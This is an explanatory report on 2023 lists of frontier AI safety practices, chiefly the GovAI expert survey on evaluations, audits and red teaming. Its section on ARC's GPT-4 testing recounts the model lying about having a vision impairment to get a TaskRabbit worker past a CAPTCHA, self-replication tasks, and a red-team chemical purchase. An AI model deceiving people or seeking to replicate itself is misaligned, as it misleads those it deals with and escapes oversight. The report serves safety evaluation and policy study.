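# Expert surveys and government guidance on evaluating frontier AI in 2023: the lists of best practice and how much agreement stood behind them

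## Why lists of best practice appeared in 2023

Frontier AI models are highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. In 2023, researchers and governments drew up several lists of what the companies developing them should do to find and limit the dangers, especially before release. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists 50 recommended practices and reports how far 51 experts agreed with them. Other researchers reviewed techniques that companies could use to assess risk, and in the autumn the UK government published a catalogue of safety processes for frontier AI.

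In the months before the survey, developers had released several powerful systems, and millions of people were using products that contained them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had become more explicit about their goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues call companies with this goal AGI labs, and they include Microsoft and Meta because both do similar research. The companies had taken some safety measures, but Schuett and colleagues judged that best practices had not yet emerged.

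The lists give testing a central place because general-purpose models acquire capabilities during training that their developers often do not expect, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) pointed out. A company could train a model that is good at cyberattacks or deception without having sought either skill, and its engineers would learn of it only by examining the model.

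### Four kinds of check

In a risk assessment, a company identifies what could go wrong with a model, analyses how likely and how serious the harm would be, and decides whether it can accept the risk. Shevlane and colleagues say a company should use an assessment before release to decide whether the model is safe to deploy and which guardrails it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in March 2023, describes something close to this for cybersecurity. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of source code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was good at drafting realistic phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) when given background information on the target. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was not vastly better than its predecessors at cyberattack tasks but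 could make certain steps of an attack cheaper. The company trained the model to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring.

A dangerous capability evaluation has the narrower aim of finding out whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, leaving aside whether anyone will ask it to. The best-known early case concerns self-replication. Before GPT-4 came out, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and earn the money to keep running. Barnes described her ARC team's method in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a magazine interview of June 2023. The testers imagined the easiest route by which an AI system could seize power and turned the hardest steps into tasks, such as using a credit card to set up a server with a copy of the model on it. They described the task and the available tools to the model and watched where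 it failed. If they thought a slightly better tool would have got it past that point, they supplied the tool and tried again.

The team improvised some of this help. It had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person acted as the web browser and carried out the model's commands. Sometimes the testers chose the most promising of several options the model generated, or corrected facts it had made up. They wanted to estimate the most the model could do, since users might later find better ways to draw out its abilities. In one task GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs, and it messaged a worker on the odd-job platform TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. It did less well in other tasks. In a phishing exercise that Barnes described, the model had all the steps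 but in the wrong order, with the email before the fake website it was meant to link to. ARC's preliminary finding was that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

Red teaming is more open-ended. A red team acts as an attacker and looks for any flaws it can find, without a fixed task or a pass mark. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to help examine GPT-4, and began recruiting them in August 2022, the month the model finished training. One of them, working on chemistry, connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking supplier catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar compounds that were on sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address. Nobody had specified in advance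 that the tester should look for weak checks at chemical suppliers. The choice of experts can also leave gaps. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that the selection probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

Shevlane and colleagues define a third-party model audit as an evaluation by an independent, external auditor who judges, or helps others judge, whether it is safe to deploy a model or train a new one. If an outside body had received the final version of GPT-4, tested it for self-replication with full technical access, and delivered a verdict that OpenAI had to weigh before release, that would have been an audit. The auditor could have used capability evaluations, red teaming or both, because what makes an evaluation an audit is who carries it out and what the result is for.

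In practice people used the labels loosely. OpenAI described ARC's work on GPT-4 as part of its red teaming, Schuett and colleagues cited it as an example of dangerous capability evaluation, and enough people mistook it for an audit that the testers later published a correction. The distinctions still matter because one kind of finding does not replace the others. For instance, the red team that looked at unconventional weapons examined what GPT-4 could contribute but did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use it that way, and a full risk assessment needs to address both.

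### Practice in spring 2023

No law or shared standard required OpenAI to let ARC test GPT-4, and OpenAI set the terms. ARC received several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, often brings out abilities that ordinary prompting does not. ARC also never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote in its system card that ARC would have to fine-tune the final model and run experiments on it before anyone could reliably judge these capabilities, but it released the model before that was done.

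ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post that was online by May 2024, says that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's model Claude, and describes both exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations. The team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would influence release. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes the Claude work more favourably, as participation in third-party testing and evaluation. The two accounts are compatible, since outsiders did test the model, but only METR's mentions that the findings had no guaranteed effect on release.

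Schuett and colleagues looked for public evidence of what else the companies were doing. Red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AGI labs also conducted extensive risk assessments before release, but the researchers found no public information on risk assessments before training. OpenAI had announced plans to commission third-party audits, but the researchers found no similar announcement from the other two. As far as they could tell from public sources, none of the labs had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, all of which are among the survey's 50 practices. The companies may have done more than they disclosed.

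A company that wanted to follow a standard could not easily find one either. ARC was drafting one for dangerous capability evaluations, with a limit at the point where a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted, but Barnes said in June 2023 that her team was still working out how such a limit would operate. The team, which later became METR, wrote on an early version of its website that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative and was unsure whether it would set standards. Skilled testers were also scarce outside AI companies. In a June submission to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) asked the government to require external red teaming before the release of advanced systems. It added that good external options had to exist first, because people with the necessary skills worked almost exclusively inside private AI companies.

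### From experiment to law

Schuett and colleagues place their survey in a simple model of how a safety practice becomes law:

1. Different companies experiment with different governance mechanisms.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. The best practices inform the work of standard-setting bodies.
4. Lawmakers write the standards into law.

The survey was meant to help with the second step. A list that many experts support gives companies something to compare themselves with and gives standards bodies and legislators a starting point. According to the paper, the steps often run in parallel, so the survey might also inform standards and law directly.

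In 2023 these steps overlapped, as the caveat allows. While ARC was still working out what a proper test looked like, the European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, which the survey paper predicted would contain rules for developers of general-purpose systems. Researchers were adapting existing risk management standards to such developers, and the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other organisations together, had begun work on shared protocols for large models. All of this drew on little experience. The most prominent outside test of a frontier model had used early versions of it, under a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody had a set of comparable trials that would show which method worked best.

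Schuett and colleagues likewise took some of their survey's statements from what individual companies were doing, and others from companies' plans, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts. "Best practice" therefore often meant a practice that informed people recommended, whether or not any company had tried it. Companies also faced obstacles to developing common practices by themselves. Participants at a workshop that GovAI held during the survey noted that a company might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did too, and that cooperation between competitors could conflict with antitrust law.

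Events moved quickly once the survey had begun:

- **26 April to 8 May 2023:** GovAI runs the survey.
- **4 May:** The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies go to the White House at the invitation of Vice President Kamala Harris to discuss the risks of AI.
- **5 May:** GovAI holds its online workshop, which 21 of the invited experts attend.
- **July:** The White House announces voluntary commitments by AI companies, which include red teaming. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces as such.
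- **25 September:** An introduction to a planned international meeting, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), appears.
- **Shortly before the summit:** The UK government publishes its catalogue, and seven companies publish safety policies of their own.
- **1 and 2 November:** The summit takes place at Bletchley Park. According to the ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and participants agree that frontier models should undergo safety tests both before and after release.

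Six months after the survey closed, governments and leading companies had endorsed the general idea of testing before release. The summit's agenda still listed new standards as a possible area for collaboration.

### What "agreement" can mean

Experts can agree with a recommended practice, such as third-party audits, in at least four ways. Evidence that they agree in one way is often poor evidence that they agree in another.

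The least demanding form of agreement is accepting a principle. The survey's one-sentence statement on audits is that AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. Someone can support this without any view on how an audit works. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statements raised agreement, but they defended it on the grounds that broad support for general ideas helps people see which ones are worth making concrete.

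Accepting a precise specification of an audit is harder than supporting audits in general. Two supporters could disagree about whether the auditor gets the final model, whether and for how long it can fine-tune the model, whether it may publish its findings, and which results stop a release. ARC's work on GPT-4 might satisfy someone with a loose idea of an audit, but it would not satisfy anyone who insists on access to the released version. Supporters might also have different timeframes in mind, since the survey did not specify when companies should adopt a practice. According to the survey paper, some respondents may have read a statement as applying now, and others as applying when AGI is close.

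A team that spends a month testing for self-replication has a month less to test for cyberattack capabilities, and the shortage of testers that Anthropic described makes such choices unavoidable. The survey didn't ask respondents to choose between practices. They rated each one separately and could strongly agree with all 50. Their average ratings show which practices they supported more strongly, but not which ones they would keep if a company could carry out only a few.

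Finally, a company can act on a practice, with or without the other kinds of agreement. OpenAI gave ARC access to GPT-4 before anyone had settled what a proper evaluation required. A company may also endorse audits but postpone them. Schuett and colleagues thought it unlikely that the AGI labs were following every practice on the list to a sufficient degree, even though respondents from those labs gave the practices higher average ratings than respondents from academia or civil society did.

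## The GovAI survey of 51 experts

Schuett and colleagues sent their survey to 92 people they regarded as leading experts on AGI safety and governance. Fifty-one answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a response rate of 55.4%, which is high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. Twenty-five respondents reported working at an AGI lab, and most of the others worked in academia, at think tanks or at nonprofit organisations. Thirty-three agreed to be named, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord and eleven people from Google DeepMind.

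### How the survey worked

Respondents first read definitions of "AGI", "AGI labs" and "AGI safety and governance practices". The last meant a company's internal policies, processes and organisational structures for reducing risk. Respondents then rated statements, nearly all of the form "AGI labs should do X", on a five-point scale: strongly disagree (-2), somewhat disagree (-1), neither agree nor disagree (0), somewhat agree (1) and strongly agree (2). They could also answer "I don't know".

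The experts had to answer 30 of the 50 statements and could skip the other 20. Between 36 and 39 people answered each optional statement, for a total of 2,285 answers across the survey. The researchers counted "I don't know" as an answer in the published percentages but left it out of the means. This makes a good deal of difference at the bottom of the list but little at the top, where almost everyone had an opinion.

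The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Someone who rated all 50 statements in that time spent about 13 seconds on each.

The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method because it gives a more striking result. They later published the code and the data, except for demographic details and written comments that might have identified respondents. They also disclosed where they had departed from the plan. They had intended to use regressions to estimate how a respondent's sector or gender affected the answers, but the sample was too small, so they relied on simpler tests that were also in the plan. As planned, they also used an algorithm to group respondents with similar answers and backgrounds. It worked best with four groups, but these overlapped too much for the researchers to identify distinct camps, which they said might be partly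 due to the small sample.

The statements covered development, deployment, monitoring, risk management, external scrutiny, information security, communication and culture. Some described practices that at least one company already followed, such as pre-deployment risk assessments and dangerous capability evaluations. The statement on third-party model audits came from a plan OpenAI had announced in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and it promised more detail later in the year. The statements on governance audits and safety incident reporting came from the research literature. Some lab employees were therefore rating practices that their employers had already adopted or promised.

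### The five leading practices

The five statements with the highest mean agreement were, in shortened form, that AGI labs should:

- look for and weigh the dangers of a powerful model before releasing it, taking "extensive measures" to do so;
- run evaluations "to assess their models' dangerous capabilities", such as misuse potential, the ability to manipulate people, and power-seeking behaviour;
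- "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models";
- establish "appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment", for instance on who can use a model and whether it can access the internet;
- "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models".

All 51 respondents answered these five statements. The counts come from the full results that Schuett and colleagues published with the paper.

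| Practice | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | 43 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions | 42 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
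| Red teaming | 42 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.76 |

The paper's headline figure is that 98% of respondents, or 50 of 51, agreed with each of these practices. The remaining response to each practice was neutral or unsure, except for disagreement with audits and strong disagreement with red teaming.

Two other practices also had the support of 50 people: monitoring deployed systems and their uses, and reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it. Schuett and colleagues chose the five in the table by mean score. Red teaming, in fifth place, averaged 1.76, and monitoring averaged 1.75. If a single respondent had rated monitoring one step higher, the two would have tied.

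The phrase "testing before release" describes only some of the leading group. Risk assessments, audits and red teaming are specified as happening before deployment, but the statement on dangerous capability evaluations gives no timing, and the safety restrictions apply after deployment.

### Agreement across the whole list

Support for the other 45 statements was weaker but still high. Mean agreement across the whole list was 1.39, roughly halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed, 4.6% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know. More than half of respondents strongly agreed with 28 of the practices, and nobody disagreed with seven of them. The only practice without majority support was notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, which 42.1% agreed with.

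Four of the 50 statements concern risk assessments at different points in a model's life, and support for them varied. Of the 51 respondents, 50 wanted an assessment before deployment and 48 wanted one before training. Fewer, 41, agreed that a significant update, such as additional fine-tuning, should be treated like a new model and the assessment repeated. Thirty-six respondents rated the statement that internal use of a model, for instance to write code, should be treated like an external release, and 28 of them agreed.

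Similarly, nearly everyone supported "appropriate" safety restrictions on deployment, but specific ways of limiting a release scored lower. Staged deployment, in which a company starts with few users and adds more as its confidence grows, averaged 1.33. The statement that labs should strongly consider offering powerful models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model without receiving a copy, averaged 1.19. Schuett and colleagues suspected that these statements were too general, since the right way to release a model may depend on the circumstances. They also pointed out that "strongly consider" was softer than the wording elsewhere in the list, so the API statement might have scored even lower with firmer wording.

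Respondents supported some demanding measures. Forty-five of 51 agreed that a lab's information security should grow with the capabilities of its models until it matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies. Forty-seven agreed that a lab should pause development if it detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and 38 of them agreed strongly. The researchers acknowledged that this left open exactly what a lab should do after detecting them, and whether several labs could pause together.

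Average agreement ranged from 1.29 to 1.39 for board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams. These are ordinary parts of risk management in other industries, but Schuett and colleagues had found none of them at any of the labs. They called this combination of fairly strong support and no visible adoption a "noticeable gap".

### The bottom of the list

Even the seven lowest-rated practices had positive mean scores, so agreement outweighed disagreement. The number of people who rated them varied because rating five of the seven was optional.

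| Practice | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise risk management | 29 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 51 | 1.00 |
| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 28 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 36 | 0.97 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 37 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 51 | 0.90 |
| Notify affected parties | 20 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 36 | 0.89 |
| Scrutiny by researchers from other labs | 23 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39 | 0.72 |
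| Avoid capability jumps | 21 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 37 | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs | 16 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 38 | 0.44 |

The practice that drew the most disagreement in the survey was avoiding capability jumps, which means not deploying a model much more capable than any existing one. This would oblige the company with the best model to hold it back, and six people (16.2%) disagreed with it. Six (15.4%) opposed letting researchers from rival labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment.

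A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to the statement on enterprise risk management, which means managing risks across a whole organisation within one framework. The statement gave two examples, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO 31000. Schuett and colleagues concluded that many people did not know what the term meant, and that they should have explained it better. Of the 38 respondents who gave an opinion, 29 agreed. A similarly phrased statement on information security standards scored much higher, with a mean of 1.48.

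Uncertainty also lowered support for the proposal that labs, before deploying a powerful model, notify the people it will harm. Two of 36 respondents disagreed, but eight did not know. Neutral answers explain much of why the proposal to notify other labs lacked majority support. Eleven of 38 respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest share for any statement. Excluding the six who did not know, exactly half of the remaining 32 supported it.

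Schuett and colleagues thought that notifying other labs might have scored low because respondents had substantive objections or considered it unrealistic. The researchers were somewhat more optimistic about whether it was realistic, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude, which suggested to them that labs might already be warning each other. They conceded that this could have been a coincidence. A shared release date is also weak evidence because competitors may time their releases against each other without talking.

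Nearly three quarters of respondents agreed that labs should notify a state actor, but most of them only "somewhat", so the mean understates how many supported it. A related statement, that labs should register large training runs with an appropriate state actor, averaged 1.06. The researchers deliberately did not specify which state actor would be appropriate, and they speculated that this made respondents hesitate.

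Four of the five lowest-rated practices would involve competitors, governments or affected people before a release. Audits and red teaming also involve outsiders, but the company commissions them and can negotiate the terms, as OpenAI did with ARC. Respondents may have preferred scrutiny that companies can control, or they may have doubted that competitors and governments would use the information well. The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons.

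A statement can also be controversial without having a low mean. Seven people disagreed that labs should refrain from open-sourcing powerful models (publishing them so that others can download and modify them) unless labs can show that doing so is sufficiently safe. That is more than disagreed with any statement in the table, but the mean was still 1.25 because 29 people strongly agreed. Seven people also disagreed with treating updates like new models, which had a mean of 1.14.

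### Fifty more practices from the respondents

At the end of the survey, respondents could name practices they thought were missing. Schuett and colleagues listed another 50, rephrasing the answers to keep respondents anonymous. That count is slightly too high because some entries overlap. Two both recommend realistic models of catastrophic risk, for example, and the researchers acknowledged that some others were variations on statements already in the survey.

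Only two suggestions came from more than one respondent. Two people proposed an internal review board, and two proposed a "merge-and-assist" clause, in which a lab promises to stop competing with another project that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. Several people also raised the wider problem of balancing profit against benefits to society. Their proposals included an independent board of directors whose members have technical expertise in AI safety and a mandate to put society's interests above those of shareholders.

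Some suggestions would have made the survey's testing practices more specific. One was to evaluate a model during training and be prepared to stop any run that looks dangerous. Another was to track and report how well models can automate AI research. One respondent wanted labs to set "red lines" for their work in advance. This would have addressed a gap in the survey's statement on pausing, which doesn't specify how dangerous a capability must be. Other respondents wanted labs to protect whistleblowers, write deployment plans for an AGI, and publish an annual report comparing the predicted effects of their work with the actual ones.

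Other suggestions concerned people outside the field. Respondents proposed citizens' assemblies on how much risk is acceptable, feedback from communities that the models affect, and disclosure of the labour practices behind the models and their environmental impact. The original 50 statements include little of this kind, mainly monitoring a model's impact on society and notifying affected parties.

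Schuett and colleagues said the additions showed that their 50 practices were not sufficient for good governance of AGI labs. The other respondents never rated the new ideas, however, so no one knows how much support they had. An idea that one person proposed might have scored as high as red teaming or as low as notifying other labs.

### The workshop of 5 May

The 21 people who attended GovAI's workshop talked for an hour under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They mainly discussed what was preventing best practices from emerging, which the rating scale could not capture.

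One attendee distinguished obstacles to identifying best practices from obstacles to getting companies to adopt them. Attendees said the first kind included a lack of suitable evaluation criteria, for example for model audits and dangerous capability evaluations. Almost every survey respondent wanted labs to do both, but without criteria nobody could tell whether a lab had done them well. Terms such as "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" also lacked agreed definitions. Refining a practice takes several rounds of trial and correction, while the technology changes quickly. Attendees added that experts disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive and that many existing initiatives did not address the particular problems of AGI labs.

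The obstacles to adoption came mostly from competition and law. Besides antitrust concerns and the fear of being the only lab to give up profit, attendees mentioned an incentive to race: "if we do not get there first, a less responsible actor will". They also worried about liability, because if a lab identifies and discloses a risk, a future plaintiff could use that information against it in court.

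These obstacles affect practices that had strong support in the survey. Forty-nine of 51 respondents wanted labs to report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs, and 32 of 37 wanted them to publish the results of internal risk assessments, or at least summaries. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to avoid both, and perhaps a reason not to look hard for risks. Antitrust concerns are most relevant to arrangements between labs, such as mutual scrutiny or a coordinated pause.

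Workshop participants then discussed research that might help. They asked how to test in a falsifiable way whether an AI system is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. They asked how to define thresholds, such as the amount of computing power that makes a training run "large", and how to adjust them over time. They also asked how outsiders could examine a model without learning sensitive information, how companies could monitor the use of their systems while respecting privacy, and what a robust auditing system would need.

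Enforcement was a central theme in participants' suggestions for making progress. They suggested that a third party could check whether labs follow the practices and could voice concerns more freely than the labs' own staff. They also discussed putting pressure on labs through binding regulation or greater public awareness, and analyzing in detail what each lab was already doing so that others could see the gaps.

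### What the results were for

Schuett and colleagues encouraged AGI labs to begin by comparing their own practices with the list and acting on any major blind spots. They gave priority to three areas. Labs that had announced third-party audits should follow through on them. Dangerous capability evaluations deserved strong support, along with more work on how to respond to a bad result, for example by coordinating a temporary pause on large training runs. Labs should also seriously consider adding the risk management structures they lacked, such as a board committee or an internal audit team.

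The researchers also thought governments could use the results. In the United States, where most of the labs were based, the ratings could help regulators and legislators prioritize interventions. In the European Union, the results could inform the debate over how the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems, and in the United Kingdom, the drafting of new AI regulations. In *New Survey*, a summary published on GovAI's website on 5 June 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues added that the findings could help the UK put the right guardrails in place for frontier AI systems. The researchers thought other developers of increasingly general systems could use the practices too, since most of them do not depend on a company aiming to build AGI.

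They were most specific about standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, were developing standards to accompany the AI Act, including some for risk management. Schuett and colleagues argued that these should include risk assessments before training, dangerous capability evaluations, and a pause if an evaluation reveals sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They also noted that the draft law's article on risk management did not explicitly mention internal audit, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

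Two outside reviewers in the *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* later rated the paper highly and considered it valuable for policy, but raised concerns about the sample and about how far agreement in principle carries over into practice. For example, the statement on assessing risks before training does not specify which models count as powerful or which findings should prevent a training run from starting.

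## What the survey's near-unanimity can and cannot show

The 98% figure in the GovAI survey represents 50 out of 51 people. Schuett and colleagues called it "Broad Expert Consensus" and described "overwhelming support". Whether those descriptions are accurate depends on how the researchers chose participants and what they asked them to agree to.

### Who the 51 were

Schuett and colleagues used a purposive sample, meaning that they chose whom to invite based on expertise instead of drawing people at random. They chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and jobs, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. This is a sensible way to find informed people in a small field, but the result depends heavily on the researchers' view of the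 field. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their list was probably biased towards experts they already knew.

Twenty-five of the 51 respondents (49%) reported working at an AGI lab. The paper's demographic table gives 43.9% because respondents could tick several sectors and the percentages are shares of the 57 ticks. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. The other 13 lab respondents are anonymous, so nobody outside the project can work out the balance between companies, but at least a fifth of the sample worked at Google DeepMind. One named respondent, Robert Trager, worked at GovAI itself.

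No respondent reported working in government, although three preferred not to give their sector. One of the two evaluators for The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public reviews of research, overstated the range of respondents by describing the support as extending across "AGI labs, governments, and civil society".

The same evaluator worried that safety-minded people were over-represented. The other suspected that the survey was circular, because the researchers had taken some statements from what labs were doing or planning and then asked lab staff whether they agreed. (The Unjournal disclosed a minor conflict of interest in this second evaluation.) The published results allow a partial check, because they include separate averages for 22 respondents from academia and civil society. If lab staff had been endorsing their employers' habits, they should have rated the leading practices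 much higher than these outsiders did. Lab staff rated third-party model audits at 1.80, against the outsiders' 1.82, and dangerous capability evaluations at 1.92, against 1.91. The widest gap among the five leading practices was for safety restrictions, at 1.92 against 1.73. The near-unanimity therefore did not depend on the lab staff.

The worry about safety-minded respondents is harder to check. Besides their views on the practices, respondents gave only their gender and sector, so readers cannot sort the answers by how worried people were about AGI. Sector may be a poor substitute, because an academic who studies catastrophic risk from AI may have more in common with a safety researcher at Google DeepMind than with most other academics. Schuett and colleagues suggested that future surveys also include people from safety engineering, science and technology studies, and industries such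 as aviation and nuclear power. Someone with years of experience of aviation audits might also support audits for AI, but have firmer views about what makes them useless.

### The 41 people who did not answer

The researchers invited 92 people, and 41 did not respond. Support for any of the leading practices among the full group could therefore have been anywhere from 54% (50 of 92), if every non-respondent disagreed, to 99% (91 of 92), if they all agreed.

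Neither extreme is likely. The researchers had picked the non-respondents in the same way as the respondents, and busy people ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their opinions. But an expert who disliked the survey's framing, or thought AGI a distraction, had more reason than most to ignore it. Support would have fallen below 90% if nine of the 41 non-respondents had not agreed.

At least 47 respondents supported each of 16 of the 50 practices, including pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear. That is more than half of the 92 people invited, so a majority of the invited experts agreed with these practices whatever the rest thought. The responses do not establish such a majority for the other 34 practices. They could not have done so for the 20 optional statements, because at most 39 people answered any of them.

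A conventional margin of error would make the agreement among experts look more certain. If 50 of 51 people in a random sample agreed, the standard calculation would give a range from about 90% to almost 100%. That range covers only how much the result would vary if the researchers repeatedly drew 51 people at random from the same population, and they did not choose their respondents at random. It makes no allowance for experts missing from the list, invitations that people ignored, or the wording of the questions, which are the most likely sources of error here. The paper's charts show 95% confidence intervals around the average scores. These help a reader see how much the respondents' answers varied, but they do not measure how far the respondents differ from experts in general.

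Schuett and colleagues were less worried about the small sample because their 92 invitees included many of the leading experts in a relatively small field. That is a fair answer to concerns about size, and if the list covered most of the field, the range from 54% to 99% would reasonably describe what the field might think. But more replies from the 92 would not have helped if the list left out a whole group of experts.

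The answers may also not have been fully independent. The GovAI workshop took place while the survey was open. The researchers had invited the same people to both and reminded attendees to fill in the survey. Some respondents may therefore have answered after an hour of discussing best practices with colleagues and the researchers. The published results don't separate early answers from late ones.

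### What the statements left open

None of the five leading statements specifies a deadline, a budget, an auditor or a result that would stop a release. The statement that labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions is also vague. Nobody disagreed with it, but disagreeing would have meant favouring no restrictions or inappropriate ones.

The statement on pausing is similarly open to interpretation, because it applies when a lab detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". One expert might think a model reaches that point when it gives a novice useful help with a cyberattack, and another only when it can copy itself to new servers and resist removal. Both could tick "strongly agree" while wanting labs to pause at very different points. The 47 people who supported the statement agreed that some level of danger should trigger a pause, but their answers don't show which level they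 had in mind.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had contributed to the high agreement. They still called the agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could then fill in the details of the popular practices. They also said that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice remained "very much up for debate".

This is a good defence of the survey as a way of setting an agenda. In spring 2023 it was useful to know that few people in this group objected in principle to outside auditors, because a standards body could begin with how to audit a model and spend less time on whether to do it. The defence is weaker for the ranking of the practices, because some statements were more abstract than others. The researchers concluded that two statements, on enterprise risk management and security standards, had drawn many "I don't know" answers because their examples were too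 specific. They also thought some deployment statements had scored lower because they were too general. If wording could push scores in both directions, part of the gap between the top and the middle of the list may come from how the researchers phrased the practices rather than what people thought of them.

Abstract wording helps a statement gain support, but some fairly concrete demands were also well supported, such as reporting accidents to state actors and other labs, or matching the security of intelligence agencies.

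The statements also don't mention trade-offs. One of the evaluators for The Unjournal asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". A survey could test this by specifying the delay, for example by asking whether a lab should wait three months for an external audit while a competitor releases a similar model. Some of the 50 supporters would surely still say yes, but we can't estimate how many from the existing responses.

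In their policy advice, Schuett and colleagues wrote that their findings suggest AGI labs need to improve their risk management. The other evaluator found it hard to see how this followed from the results. The objection is right about the ratings, which record only what respondents thought labs should do. The evidence that labs fell short came from the researchers' separate search for public information about them.

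### Agreement bias

Survey respondents tend to agree with a statement somewhat more often than they would choose the same view from several alternatives. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It can arise from politeness or from haste, since a reader who skims a plausible statement thinks first of reasons it might be true. Researchers can look for it by including some opposing statements. Someone who agrees both that labs should commission external audits and that internal testing is enough has probably not weighed either statement.

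All 50 statements in the GovAI survey recommended more caution, more oversight or more openness, even those containing "not", such as the one on open-sourcing. A habit of agreeing would therefore produce the same answers as support for safety practices. Respondents also worked fast, which makes such a habit more likely.

Respondents did, however, distinguish between practices. Average scores ranged from 1.90 to 0.44, and some statements drew many "I don't know" answers or open disagreement. A uniform tendency to agree might have raised every score, but it could not have produced these differences. That tendency is a bigger problem for absolute claims, such as the finding that a majority supported 49 of the 50 practices, because several practices near the bottom had only slim majorities. Avoiding capability jumps had the support of 21 out of 37 people, so three fewer supporters would have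 left it without a majority.

Experts may be less prone to this bias than the general public, since they have thought about the subject before. But they also face pressure that most of the public does not, because an AI safety specialist who disagrees with a safety practice goes against the purpose of their profession, even in an anonymous survey. The results don't show how much of the agreement came from that pressure and how much from conviction.

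### How support falls as the duty grows

Two sets of statements in the survey, one on risk assessment and one on outside scrutiny, offer a rough test of how adding obligations to the same basic idea affects support. The percentages are shares of all answers, including "I don't know."

| Practice | Agree | Strongly agree | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98.0% | 92.2% | 51 |
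| Risk assessment before training | 94.1% | 78.4% | 51 |
| Repeating it after a significant update | 80.4% | 45.1% | 51 |
| Treating internal use like a release | 77.8% | 27.8% | 36 |
| Third-party audits of models | 98.0% | 84.3% | 51 |
| Third-party audits of governance | 86.5% | 45.9% | 37 |
| Scrutiny by researchers from rival labs | 59.0% | 17.9% | 39 |

Total agreement with risk assessment falls by about 20 percentage points from the top of the set to the bottom, while strong agreement falls by more than 64. Most respondents agreed with the wider duty, but far fewer agreed strongly. The headline figure of 98% doesn't show this difference because it combines "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree".

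The fall may be because repeating a full assessment would be expensive. A lab releases a new flagship model only occasionally, but it may update a deployed model often and use unreleased models internally every day. But internal use is also where a company might first encounter a dangerous capability, so requiring an assessment only before public release would leave a gap early in a model's life.

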